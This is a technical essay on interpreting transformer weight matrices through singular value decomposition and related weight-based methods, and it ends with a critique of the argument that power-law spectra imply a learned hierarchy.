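If removing a component damages a network, the network depends on that component, but the component wasn't necessarily learned. Staats and colleagues showed this in small image classifiers. They froze the first two layers of one network at their random starting weights and trained only the later layers. This network reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a network with every layer trained. They then removed singular values that made up 80% of the total in the first two layers of each network. The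 fully trained network still reached 50%, but the one with frozen layers did no better than guessing.

The frozen layers contained no learned information, but the network couldn't work without them because the later layers had adapted to the details of their random output. Removing most of the frozen layers' singular values destroyed those details. Training the first two layers seems to have concentrated the important information in fewer directions, which made the network more robust to removing the same share of singular values.

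Transformers can also use random weights in this way. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* trained only the input and output embeddings and left all the other layers at their random starting values. The models still learned to do arithmetic, memorise data and, to some extent, model ordinary text. The trained embeddings mapped inputs to a small set of directions along which the random layers already carried out a suitable computation. Every MLP matrix in such a model follows the Marchenko-Pastur law exactly as well as it did before training, and what the model learned is in the embeddings.

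## What the singular vectors of MLP weights represent

Removing singular values from a matrix shows only how much a model depends on them, but the singular vectors may reveal more about what they do. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of Conjecture reported that many singular vectors in GPT-2 correspond to recognisable topics, and proposed them as a better unit of analysis than neurons. If they are right, researchers could use a layer's weights alone to list many of the concepts it handles.

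### Turning singular vectors into lists of words

Their method has four steps:

1. Take $W_{in}$ or $W_{out}$ from one block and compute its singular value decomposition.
2. Keep the right singular vectors of $W_{in}$ or the left ones of $W_{out}$, which lie in the residual stream.
3. Project each vector onto the vocabulary.
4. Starting with the largest singular values, read the highest-scoring tokens for each vector.

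Each singular vector has two lists of tokens, because the decomposition doesn't fix its sign, and flipping the sign makes the lowest-scoring tokens the highest-scoring ones. Millidge and Black often found a topic in both lists. In one attention head, for example, a direction had words about fire in one list and words about ice in the other.

Millidge and Black judged about 70–80% of the top 50 singular directions in the later blocks of GPT-2 medium to be interpretable. In one $W_{in}$ matrix, the third direction concerned politics and the fourth concerned online businesses. They found most neurons' value vectors much harder to interpret.

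To measure this more carefully, they labelled the top 40 directions of $W_{in}$ in all 24 blocks by hand, which took about six hours, or about 22 seconds per direction. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one topic, and rejected any that clearly mixed several topics. The share of interpretable directions rose almost steadily with depth, and few directions in the first five or so blocks passed.

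The first direction of a matrix usually had the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other, with no topic. Interpretability peaked among the middle directions of the 40 and then declined, and by about the 100th direction the lists mostly made no sense. Each matrix has 1,024 directions, so the method leaves most of them unexplained. The top 100 would account for only about 19% of the sum of squared singular values in a random matrix of this shape, and about 30% if the singular values fell as $r^{-1/4}$.

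As a control, Millidge and Black applied the method to random Gaussian matrices and found no topics. This shows that not every direction gives a readable list, but it doesn't show that singular vectors are more readable than other directions in the same trained matrix. A more informative control would mix the top 50 singular vectors at random and have annotators compare the resulting lists with the originals.

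### Where GPT-3 disagreed with the hand labels

Labelling by hand is too slow for larger models, so Millidge and Black also used GPT-3. They prompted it to name the topic of each list, then prompted it again to check the answer. They did this for the top 30 directions of every MLP matrix in the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2. The share of directions whose label passed this check rose from about 40–50% in early blocks to 80–90% in late ones, which matches the trend in the hand labels.

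GPT-3 accepted about 70–80% of directions at every rank, including the first. Millidge and Black called this a major inconsistency with their own hand labelling, in which they had rejected the first direction and favoured the middle ones.

The prompt may explain part of it. One of its examples was a list of 15 very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and a comma, with the supposedly correct answer that most of them are prepositions, although only five are. This example would have encouraged GPT-3 to accept lists like those of the first direction. The checking prompt had an example with the opposite mistake, in which a list with several words about balloons, wings and flying was labeled as having no shared meaning.

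Millidge and Black said that GPT-3 tended to invent topics and that the second prompt only partly corrected this. They also had no ground truth and sometimes preferred GPT-3's answer to their own. The increase with depth is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### Deleting a direction

If a singular vector represents a concept, deleting it should affect that concept more than others. To delete the i-th direction, Millidge and Black replaced the matrix W with

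$$\hat W = W - s_i\,u_i v_i^T.$$

They tested this on an attention head in block 22, using a prompt that strongly suggests the word "fire". Deleting the fire direction lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting other directions did. Deleting a direction associated with ice raised the log-probability of "fire".

This shows that the head was using the fire direction on this prompt. However, we'd expect this kind of effect given how the direction was chosen. If a component near the end of the network writes a vector that raises the score of "fire", removing that vector will usually lower the score. The test was also on an attention head, so it provides little evidence about MLP layers.

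Deleting a direction from one attention head or MLP layer rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. Millidge and Black suggested that many layers do similar processing, so other layers can make up for the loss.

### Nearly equal singular values

A more basic objection is that equal singular values leave their vectors undetermined, as noted earlier. If two singular values both equal s, their two terms are

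$$s\,u_1v_1^T+s\,u_2v_2^T = s\,[u_1\;u_2]\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}[v_1\;v_2]^T .$$

For any rotation matrix R, the identity matrix in the middle equals $RR^T$. We can therefore write the same sum as

$$s\,\big([u_1\;u_2]R\big)\big([v_1\;v_2]R\big)^T,\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is an equally valid decomposition of the same matrix. If $v_1$ is a direction for politics and $v_2$ is one for sport, rotating them by 45° gives one vector that mixes the two topics and another that contrasts them.

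Singular values in a trained matrix are almost never exactly equal, but small differences cause nearly the same problem. Compare

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0.01\\0.01&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 1.01 and 1 for the first matrix, and about 1.016 and 0.994 for the second. The singular vectors of the first lie along the axes, but those of the second are 32° away from the axes. If the top-left entry were 2 instead of 1.01, the same change would rotate the singular vectors by only 0.6°.

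In a spectrum that falls as $r^{-1/4}$, neighbouring singular values differ by about 2.5% at rank 10 and 0.5% at rank 50. Singular vectors are less well determined when their singular values are close together, so those with the largest singular values are better determined than the rest. When a reader raised this problem in 2022, the researchers replied that the singular values in their attention example were reasonably far apart. But that matrix has only 64 nonzero singular values, while an MLP matrix in GPT-2 medium has 1,024.

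The readable lists are some evidence that the top few dozen directions don't severely mix unrelated topics, because the annotators would have rejected lists that did. Mixing could explain why the lists stop making sense for smaller singular values. The matrix might still act on clear topics there, but the singular vectors wouldn't separate them.

### Directions that settle late in training

Conjecture found that these directions take their final form late in Pythia's training, long after the spectrum has settled. For each checkpoint, the researchers took the top 20 tokens for each of the top 30 directions and counted exact matches with the lists from the final checkpoint. The number of matches rose steeply near the end of training. Many of the final directions were interpretable, although generally less clear than in GPT-2.

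The early lists were consistently uninterpretable. Once topics appeared, they drifted instead of moving steadily towards their final form. Conjecture suggested that this could mean either that the model's representations form late or that singular vectors are a poor way to track them.

The second explanation is quite plausible. In the two-matrix example above, the singular values changed by less than 1% while the vectors turned by 32°. Small changes to a trained matrix could therefore rotate its singular vectors substantially without changing much of what it does. The count of exact matches also has to rise at the end, because the last checkpoint matches itself perfectly. The learning rate had fallen to a tenth of its peak by then, so the weights were changing slowly.

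Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing the space spanned by all 30 directions across checkpoints. If that space stopped changing early while the individual vectors kept rotating within it, the late matches would mostly reflect mixing.

### More features than directions

The singular vectors on the residual side of an MLP weight matrix are perpendicular to each other, so there are at most d of them, where d is the width of the residual stream. If a layer stores more than d features in superposition, they can't all have their own singular vectors. Even two features can't each have their own if they aren't perpendicular.

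Suppose $W_{out}$ writes a "Monday" vector $f_1$ when the neurons show pattern $a_1$, and a "Tuesday" vector $f_2$ when they show pattern $a_2$:

$$W_{out}=f_1a_1^T+f_2a_2^T.$$

Suppose all four vectors have length one, the two neuron patterns are perpendicular, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are at an angle of 60°. The singular vectors on the residual side point along $f_1+f_2$ and $f_1-f_2$, with singular values of about 1.22 and 0.71. These values are far apart, so the singular vectors are well defined, but neither singular vector is one that the layer writes for a single day.

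The list for the first vector would probably consist of days of the week, so an annotator would call it interpretable. The second would have "Monday" at one end and "Tuesday" at the other. The opposites that Millidge and Black found, such as fire and ice, may likewise be contrasts between separate features.

They accepted that singular vectors can't recover every feature in superposition, but suggested that a singular vector might represent a useful average of similar features, as it does in this example. The average can help us find out what a layer is about, but the layer itself doesn't compute with it.

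### Readable lists from simple word counts

A readable list also doesn't show that a network has processed meaning, because simple word counts can produce one. Latent semantic analysis, an old method for searching documents, builds a table of how often each word occurs in each document, with a row for each word and a column for each document.

Suppose documents 1 and 2 each contain "dog" twice and "cat" twice, and documents 3 and 4 each contain "tax" once and "budget" once. The first word-side singular vector is then an equal mixture of "dog" and "cat", with a singular value of 4. The second is an equal mixture of "tax" and "budget", with a singular value of 2. The two vectors correspond to two topics, although the table contains only word counts.

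Token embeddings also reflect which words occur together. If an MLP matrix mainly acts along the directions in which the embeddings vary most, its singular vectors will give readable lists of tokens, whatever the layer does with those directions. We could test this by decomposing the embedding matrix and checking whether the MLP's lists contain topics that the embedding's lists don't.

### Association and use

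A list of tokens shows which words a direction is associated with, but not whether the model uses that direction or what happens when it does. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) addresses these questions with two measurements in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 blocks with gated MLP layers. The paper splits $W_{out}$ into slices of 512 neurons and decomposes each slice separately.

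First, they added each resulting direction to the residual stream and compared the change in token scores with the direction's vocabulary projection. The average rank correlation was between about −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six blocks, so the projection predicted almost nothing there. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.54 in the next twelve blocks and from 0.35 to 0.69 in the seven after that, and reached 0.91 in the last block. This fits the earlier results on the logit lens and is a reason to distrust token lists from early layers, even readable ones. The test used at most eight short texts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

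Second, they measured how much of the layer's output on Wikipedia text lay along each direction. In the five blocks they tabulated, the top singular vectors of the whole matrix each accounted for about 1.2–1.6% more of the squared length of the output than a random direction. For the directions from slices, the figure was 11–17% in four of these blocks, but no better than for the whole-matrix vectors in the last block.

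Manvi and Tajreen conclude that decomposing slices of the matrix yields more heavily used directions than decomposing the whole matrix does. But directions from different slices don't have to be perpendicular, so if one direction dominates the layer's output, it can appear in many slices and get a high score in each. The whole-matrix decomposition can count it only once. Taking more directions from each slice usually improved the reconstruction of the output only a little, which suggests that the directions overlapped a lot.

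The scores for whole-matrix singular vectors are also well above chance, though they look low. The residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction accounts for about 0.04% of the output on average. The top singular vectors each account for around 30 times as much. At the default settings there would be up to 36 of them, which together would account for about half the output. So the model uses these directions, but the measurement doesn't show whether the ones with readable lists matter more than the others.

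### Circuits made of singular vectors

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested singular directions by their effect on the model's behaviour instead of by their word lists. They decomposed the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and gave each direction a weight between 0 and 1. Keeping the model frozen, they trained these weights to reproduce its predictions with as few directions as possible.

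For most matrices, including those in the MLP layers, a direction with a weight of zero still contributed something. It contributed what it would have on a similar prompt with a different answer. The researchers used three tasks:

- Names: after "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", the model should predict "Jerry".
- Numbers: the model should complete a range of years with a later year than the first.
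- Pronouns: the model should choose "he" or "she" to match a name.

| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy with those directions | Accuracy of full model | Same prediction as full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 8.7% | 70% | 79% | 77% |
| Numbers | 4.8% | – | – | 33% |
| Pronouns | 3.2% | 75% | 77% | 86% |

Ahmad and colleagues call this high-fidelity reconstruction. That is fair for pronouns, but the predictions for numbers matched only a third of the time. Exact matches are a harsh test for numbers, because several years can be correct. The KL divergence, which measures the difference between the two probability distributions, was 0.23 for numbers, about the same as for names (0.21).

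The experiment finds the small share of directions that distinguish the two prompts, but the model may still need the rest to do the task. Two similar prompts have the same grammar and many of the same words, so a direction that handles these would contribute nearly the same thing on both. Replacing its contribution on one prompt with its contribution on the other would have little effect, even if deleting it ruined the prediction.

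The directions chosen by training reproduced the predictions much better than the directions with the largest singular values. This counts against using the size of a singular value to decide which directions matter for a particular task. But to show that singular vectors are natural units, we would need to compare them with neurons or randomly rotated directions. If equally few of those were enough, the result would show that the task is simple, not that the model computes with singular vectors.

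The most detailed examples come from attention. In one head that helps with the names task, the seventh direction separated people's names from action words, while the first direction responded almost entirely to the first token of the text. The researchers also reversed the model's choice of pronoun by changing a few attention directions, but a near-complete reversal required multiplying the singular values by large factors, such as 20. Effects at that strength may not reflect what the directions normally do.

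Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as meaningful parts of the computation. In the abstract of *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) criticize several recent studies for the same lack of justification and ask when the assumption holds.

### Detector-effector units

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) focuses on MLP layers and treats each term of a weight matrix's singular value decomposition as a "detector-effector unit". One singular vector, the detector, detects a pattern in the input, and its partner, the effector, is the vector the matrix outputs in response. In $W_{out}$, for example, the detector is a pattern of neuron activations and the effector is a direction in the residual stream.

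They then measure how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction. In the GPT-2 family, this method identified the main contributors orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a sparse autoencoder or transcoder. It requires no training, and because the units add up exactly to the original weights, it avoids the approximation error of a separate network.

An exact sum is only weak evidence that the units are the right ones. If Q is any orthogonal matrix with columns $q_i$, then

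$$W=\sum_i (Wq_i)\,q_i^T,$$

which also splits W into detectors $q_i$ and outputs $Wq_i$ with no error. The singular value decomposition differs from the others in that the outputs are perpendicular too, but we have no particular reason to expect a network's features to be perpendicular.

The nonlinearity also makes the singular directions of $W_{in}$ hard to interpret one at a time. Each direction adds something to the inputs of thousands of neurons, and each neuron responds to its total input. Suppose one direction adds 1 to a ReLU neuron's input and another adds −1. Separately, they would produce outputs of 1 and 0, but together they produce 0. The effect of one direction therefore depends on which others are active, and the decomposition of $W_{in}$ alone doesn't capture this dependence.

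### Bilinear layers

One solution is to train models whose MLP layers are easier to decompose. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the SiLU function, so each neuron multiplies two dot products. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2025) reports that these layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU.

To find out what makes the layer write along some direction p, let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be neuron i's two input vectors and $w_i$ its value vector. Then

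$$p\cdot y=\sum_i (p\cdot w_i)(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x)=x^TQx,\qquad Q=\sum_i (p\cdot w_i)\,g_iu_i^T .$$

Replacing Q with the average of Q and its transpose doesn't change the result, and makes Q symmetric. It then has perpendicular eigenvectors $q_j$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, so

$$p\cdot y=\sum_j \lambda_j\,(q_j\cdot x)^2 .$$

This decomposition accounts exactly for all the layer's matrices and its multiplication, with no interaction between the terms. Each output direction has its own set of eigenvectors, so there can be more than d in total.

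Pearce and colleagues used this to explain how a six-layer model trained on simple stories handles negation. One output feature raises positive words such as "good" after a negation like "not". It becomes active when the input contains both a negation and a feature that would otherwise raise negative words. Suppose n and b are perpendicular unit vectors for "not" and "bad". A layer that responds only to the combination can compute

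$$(n\cdot x)(b\cdot x)=\tfrac14\big((n+b)\cdot x\big)^2-\tfrac14\big((n-b)\cdot x\big)^2 .$$

If only "bad" is present, the two squares are equal and cancel. If both are present with strength 1, the result is 1. The real feature had one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66), which fits this formula. Those two eigenvectors alone gave a correlation of 0.76 with the feature's strength when it was active.

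They chose this example by hand, but the pattern seems fairly general. In three models with up to 16 layers, two eigenvectors were enough to give a correlation above 0.75 for most of the output features tested.

The example also shows that an exact decomposition needn't produce meaningful parts. The two eigenvectors are the sum and difference of "not" and "bad", and we can interpret them only because we already know those features. The method needs meaningful output directions to start from. For language models, Pearce and colleagues got these from sparse autoencoders. Most current models keep the SiLU function, so the formula isn't exact for them.

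### Decomposing parameters by their effects

Parameter decomposition keeps the idea of splitting a matrix into outer products but doesn't require them to be perpendicular. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, compare it to a singular value decomposition that allows more components than the rank of the matrix and groups weights by their effects on the model's output. They train the components to meet these conditions:

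- The components add up to the original weights. A small remainder makes up any difference.
- The model needs as few of them as possible for each token.
- Removing any combination of the unneeded components leaves the output unchanged.

A second network predicts which components the model needs for each token. During training, the method searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded components whose removal does the most damage. This makes it harder for a decomposition to succeed only because several errors cancel.

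The Monday and Tuesday example shows why minimising the number of components needed per input can find features that singular vectors miss. When the neurons have the Monday pattern, only the term $f_1a_1^T$ contributes, so the model needs one component. In the singular value decomposition, both terms contribute on both days. Both decompositions reproduce the matrix exactly, but the method will select the one with a component for each day.

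Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed an entire four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report that the components were about as interpretable as transcoder features and gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts. They also used the components to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons. This is better evidence that the model uses the components than a list of tokens would be, because the method selects components for their effect on the output.

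It still depends on the data used for training, on the second network's output and on how strongly the method penalises extra components. Singular vectors require none of these choices and take much less computation. The model is also far smaller than current ones, so we don't know whether the results will hold for larger models.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Weight-sparse transformers have most of their weights set to zero, so that each remaining weight might have a clear role. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) tests this by having a language model write a short description of when a given weight matters, then automatically checking the description on new data.

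The descriptions passed for 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones. A weight connects two specific coordinates, so this test avoids the ambiguity of singular vectors and doesn't depend on vocabulary projection. But most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no description that passed, and researchers would have to train a model to be sparse from the start to get the higher pass rate.

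## Whether a power-law spectrum shows that a model has learned a hierarchy

Because spectra are easy to compute and singular vectors are hard to interpret, it's tempting to draw conclusions from the spectrum alone. One such conclusion is that a model with power-law singular values has organised what it knows as a hierarchy. "Hierarchy" can mean several things here:

- **A tree of categories in the data.** An owl is a bird and a bird is an animal, and each item shares the features of the categories that contain it.
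- **A tree among the model's features.** The model might represent an owl as the sum of an animal direction, a bird direction and an owl direction.
- **Stages of processing across layers.** Early layers might combine tokens into phrases, and later layers might combine phrases into topics.

A model can know a tree of categories, have features that form a tree, or process information in stages, and it can have one of these without the others. If it stores "owl → bird" and "bird → animal" as unrelated associations, it knows part of the tree of categories, but its features don't form a tree. A single weight matrix can represent a tree of features, although it has no stages of processing. The argument from the spectrum is mainly about whether the model has learned a tree of features from a tree in the data.

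### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises:

1. The singular values of trained weight matrices follow a power law.
2. Learning a hierarchy produces a power law.
3. Nothing else plausible produces one.

If all three were true, a power-law spectrum would be good evidence of a learned hierarchy. The evidence described earlier supports heavy tails better than it supports power laws, but the argument has problems even if the spectra are power laws.

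Two papers on language models make a similar inference from token frequencies. *HELM* (2025) describes power-law token frequencies as "implying hierarchy among tokens". *Hyperbolic Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (2024) compares the pattern of a few common tokens and many rare ones to a branching tree, in which the common tokens represent abstract concepts. Both papers give this as a reason to build models that work in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of nodes in a tree grows with distance from the root.

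A power law is weak evidence of a hierarchy even for token frequencies. The most common tokens include "the" and the comma, which aren't general categories that contain the rarer ones. City sizes also follow a power law, but large cities don't contain the smaller ones.

The papers have better evidence from the geometry of the token embeddings. For example, *Hyperbolic Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* measures δ-hyperbolicity. Any four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two distances within the pairs. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal, and δ measures how far the points depart from this rule. But δ is also zero when all the points are equally far apart, because all three sums are then equal. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly equidistant, so a low δ needs to be compared with the value for random vectors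 before it counts as evidence of nested categories.

### How a linear network learns a tree

The best case for the second premise comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They analysed a network with two weight matrices and no nonlinearity:

$$\hat y = W_2W_1x .$$

The input x identifies an item, such as a canary, and the network learns to predict the item's properties y, such as "can fly". A single matrix could compute the same function, but two matrices learn it differently.

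The solution depends on the average of $yx^T$ over the training examples, which records how strongly each item goes with each property. Its singular value decomposition is

$$\Sigma=\sum_a s_a\,u_a v_a^T .$$

In an example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one of the vectors $v_a$ is positive for the two animals and negative for the two plants. The corresponding $u_a$ is positive for "can move" and negative for "has roots". Other terms separate the canary from the salmon and the rose from the oak, so each split in the hierarchy has its own term.

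Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for a network that starts with small random weights and has uncorrelated inputs. The product $W_2W_1$ keeps the singular vectors of Σ throughout training, while each of its singular values rises along an S-shaped curve from almost zero to $s_a$. The time it takes to get within a small distance ε of its final value is about

$$t_a=\frac{\tau}{s_a}\ln\frac{s_a}{\epsilon},$$

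where τ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. Broad splits have larger singular values because they affect more items and properties, so the network learns them first. A network with only one matrix takes about $\tau\ln(s_a/\epsilon)$, which barely depends on the size of the split, so it learns all the splits at about the same time.

This order matches an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, which separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. Before the linear network learns to separate birds from fish, it partly predicts that a salmon can fly, because a salmon is an animal and one of the animals in the training data can fly.

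To show that this holds beyond a few hand-picked items, Saxe and colleagues generated data by passing features down a tree, where each feature has a small chance of changing along each branch. They showed analytically that the singular vectors follow the branches of the tree and that broader splits have larger singular values.

A network can also learn fine distinctions before broad ones. Suppose each of four items has a similarity of 1 with itself, −0.5 with the other item in its category and 0 with the rest. The split between categories then has a strength of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the split within each category has a strength of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the network would learn the split within each category first. Saxe and colleagues suggest that a similar effect could explain why people name things fastest at a middle level, such as "bird" instead of "animal" or "robin".

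### The spectrum of a small tree

To see what kind of spectrum a tree gives, take the same four items and give each node of the tree one feature. There is one feature for all organisms, one for animals, one for plants, and one for each item:

$$Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^TY=\begin{pmatrix}3&2&1&1\\2&3&1&1\\1&1&3&2\\1&1&2&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

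The columns of Y are the canary, the salmon, the oak and the rose. Each entry of $Y^TY$ counts the features that two items share. The right singular vectors of Y are the eigenvectors of this matrix, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values:

| Direction (before scaling to length one) | What it represents | Squared singular value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | What all the items share | 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 |
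| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Animals against plants | 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | Canary against salmon | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | Oak against rose | 3 − 2 = 1 |

If we add another level to get eight items, the squared singular values are 15, 7, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Each level has twice as many splits as the one above, and each split is a little less than half as strong. The squared singular values therefore fall roughly as 1/rank, in plateaus that double in length.

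The pattern is clearer in a larger tree. With 1,024 items, the squared singular values fall from 2,047 to 1, but the product of each squared value and its rank stays between 513 and 2,047. The singular values therefore fall roughly as $r^{-1/2}$, so the rank exponent β is 1/2 and the tail exponent α is 2.

That is the spectrum of the whole map from items to features. According to Saxe and colleagues, the singular values of each of the two weight matrices in their network end up as the square roots of the map's singular values. They therefore fall as $r^{-1/4}$, which gives an α of 3. So in this simple case, a network that learns a tree develops an approximate power law.

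But the result depends on how many features the nodes have at each level. The table shows three versions of the eight-item tree. Each item has 15 features in the first and last versions, and 4 in the middle one.

| Features per node, from the root down to the items | Squared singular values | How they fall |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 85, 21, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Roughly as 1/rank² |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15, 7, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Roughly as 1/rank |
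| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 32, 24, 16, 16, 8, 8, 8, 8 | More slowly than a power law |

In the last version, the individual items have the most features of their own. If we extend it to 1,024 items, the largest squared singular value is only 11 times the smallest. All three versions have the same tree of categories, so the exponent reflects how features are distributed over the levels, and a tree needn't give a power law.

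### A lookup table with the same spectrum

Now consider a matrix that stores eight unrelated pairs, such as names and phone numbers. Let the keys $k_i$ be perpendicular vectors of length one, and the same for the values $v_i$, and store

$$W=\sqrt{15}\,v_1k_1^T+\sqrt7\,v_2k_2^T+\sqrt3\,v_3k_3^T+\sqrt3\,v_4k_4^T+v_5k_5^T+v_6k_6^T+v_7k_7^T+v_8k_8^T .$$

This sum is already a singular value decomposition. Its squared singular values are 15, 7, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the same as those of the tree. But the keys are all orthogonal to one another, and so are the values, so the pairs share no structure. They differ only in how strongly the matrix stores them, which could happen because some were more common in the training data.

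The example works for any tree or other structure. Rotations leave singular values unchanged, so we can rotate the singular vectors of a tree's matrix onto a list of unrelated keys and values. We can't tell the two matrices apart from the spectrum alone, however carefully we fit the power law. The third premise is therefore false as a claim about what a spectrum can show, regardless of which other causes are common in practice.

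The difference between the tree and the table matters for how a network generalises. Suppose we teach Saxe and colleagues' network that item i has a new property, changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. If $h_i$ is the hidden vector for item i, the network predicts the property for item j with strength

$$\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}.$$

For the eight-item tree, this gives 0.43 for the item's closest relative, 0.22 for each of the next two, and 0.09 for each of the four on the other side of the tree. For the table, it gives zero for every other item. A network that has learned the tree will predict that what is true of a canary is probably true of a robin, but the network with the table has no basis for this prediction.

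The shuffling test described earlier shows that the matrix has structure, but not whether that structure is a tree. A large lookup table would also lose its heavy tail when shuffled, if its key-value pairs differ in strength and its keys and values involve many coordinates.

### Spectra that settle too early

If the spectrum reflected a hierarchy in the way Saxe and colleagues describe, we'd expect its shape to change as the network learns finer distinctions. For the eight-item tree, with each singular value starting at 0.01, we calculate that the network takes 1.5τ to learn what all the items share, 2.1τ to learn the broadest split, 3.0τ for the middle splits and 4.6τ for the finest. At 1.5τ, the singular values for the four levels are about 3.9, 2.4, 0.9 and 0.2, and they end at 3.9, 2.6, 1.7 and 1. The ratio of the largest to the smallest falls from about 23 to 4 as the network learns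 the finer splits.

Conjecture found that the MLP spectra in Pythia had roughly settled by step 1,000, long before the singular vectors did. The models are unlikely to have learned a full hierarchy of concepts by then, so the shape of the spectra probably doesn't depend on most of what the models learn afterwards.

This is decent but not decisive evidence against the argument. Pythia's weights didn't start close to zero, so weak, fine distinctions could develop inside the random bulk without visibly changing the spectrum. In that case, though, the hierarchy wouldn't have produced the visible power law.

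The late change in the singular vectors is also ambiguous. A tree has many splits of equal strength, and the singular vectors for those splits could keep rotating among themselves even after the network had learned the tree.

### Training on matched data

A more direct test would be to train the same network on tree-shaped data and on flat data with the same spectrum. In a linear network, the growth of each singular value depends only on its starting value and on $s_a$, so the two spectra would be identical throughout training.

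In a transformer, the nonlinearity and the Adam training algorithm might make a difference. Researchers could test this with four synthetic data sets: a tree and a lookup table with power-law spectra, and a tree and a lookup table with nearly flat ones. If both power-law data sets produced weights with heavy-tailed spectra and neither of the flat ones did, the weights' spectra would reflect the spectrum of the data. If both trees produced heavy-tailed spectra and neither table did, the argument that such a spectrum shows a learned hierarchy would be much stronger.

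### Looking for nested singular vectors

The singular vectors hold the information that the spectrum discards, so they're the natural place to look for a tree. Saxe and colleagues calculated the singular vectors that different structures produce. For separate clusters, each vector picks out one cluster. For items arranged in a ring, like the months of the year, the vectors are waves of increasing frequency. For a tree, one vector separates two large branches, and others each split one of those branches further and are zero outside it. Real data can mix structures. For example, species form a tree, but the distinction between male and female cuts across its branches.

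Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, looked for this pattern in word vectors. They took their trees from WordNet, a database that records which words are more general than others. For each pair of words they calculated how much more often the words occur near each other than chance would predict:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} .$$

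Here $P_i$ is the frequency of word i and $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words i and j occur together within a short stretch of text. Word2vec, an older method, learns word vectors that are approximately the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues.

On average, M is smaller for words that are more steps apart in the tree. Nava and Wyart proved that if M depends only on this distance, is positive, and always decreases as the distance grows, then a regular binary tree has nested eigenvectors, with the broadest split before the narrower ones. This follows from the tree's symmetry. Suppose a vector is positive on one branch below a node and equally negative on the other. Any word outside both branches is equally far from matching words in each, so the two branches' contributions cancel. Multiplying by M therefore keeps the contrast inside the two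 branches.

They tested the prediction on binary trees with 15 words, using up to 5,000 trees for each root word. They took the top k eigenvectors from the real word vectors ($U_k$) and from the theory ($V_k$), and measured how far the two sets span the same space:

$$g(k)=\frac1k\,\lVert U_k^TV_k\rVert_F^2 .$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the spaces are identical and about k/15 by chance. It compares whole spaces because the directions of equally strong splits can rotate among themselves. The match was substantially better than for the same vectors with shuffled labels, both in word2vec and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B.

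This is good evidence of a tree in the word vectors, although Nava and Wyart left out ambiguous words and chose words that fit into regular trees. The result concerns the unembedding matrix, so it doesn't show that the MLP layers contain a similar tree. A model also doesn't need anything specific to hierarchies to produce this geometry. Word2vec has no layers of processing, and the same geometry follows from counting which words occur together.

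Their measurements also count against the idea that a tree must give a power law. For the organism tree, they fitted the curve

$$f(\text{distance})=1.967\,e^{-1.235\,\times\,\text{distance}},$$

so the association falls to 29% of its value with each step. The number of words at each distance only about doubles, so distant relatives add little to the broad splits. With this curve, the squared singular values of the word vectors would all lie within a factor of seven of each other in a binary tree of any size. A 1/rank law would give a factor of 1,023 for a tree with 1,023 words. The tree would be perfectly nested and its spectrum would be nowhere near a power law.

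### The random hierarchy model

Researchers can test for stages of processing by training networks on data whose hierarchy they built themselves. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model for this purpose. Its hierarchy is a tree of parts and wholes, like the words and phrases in a sentence, rather than a tree of categories.

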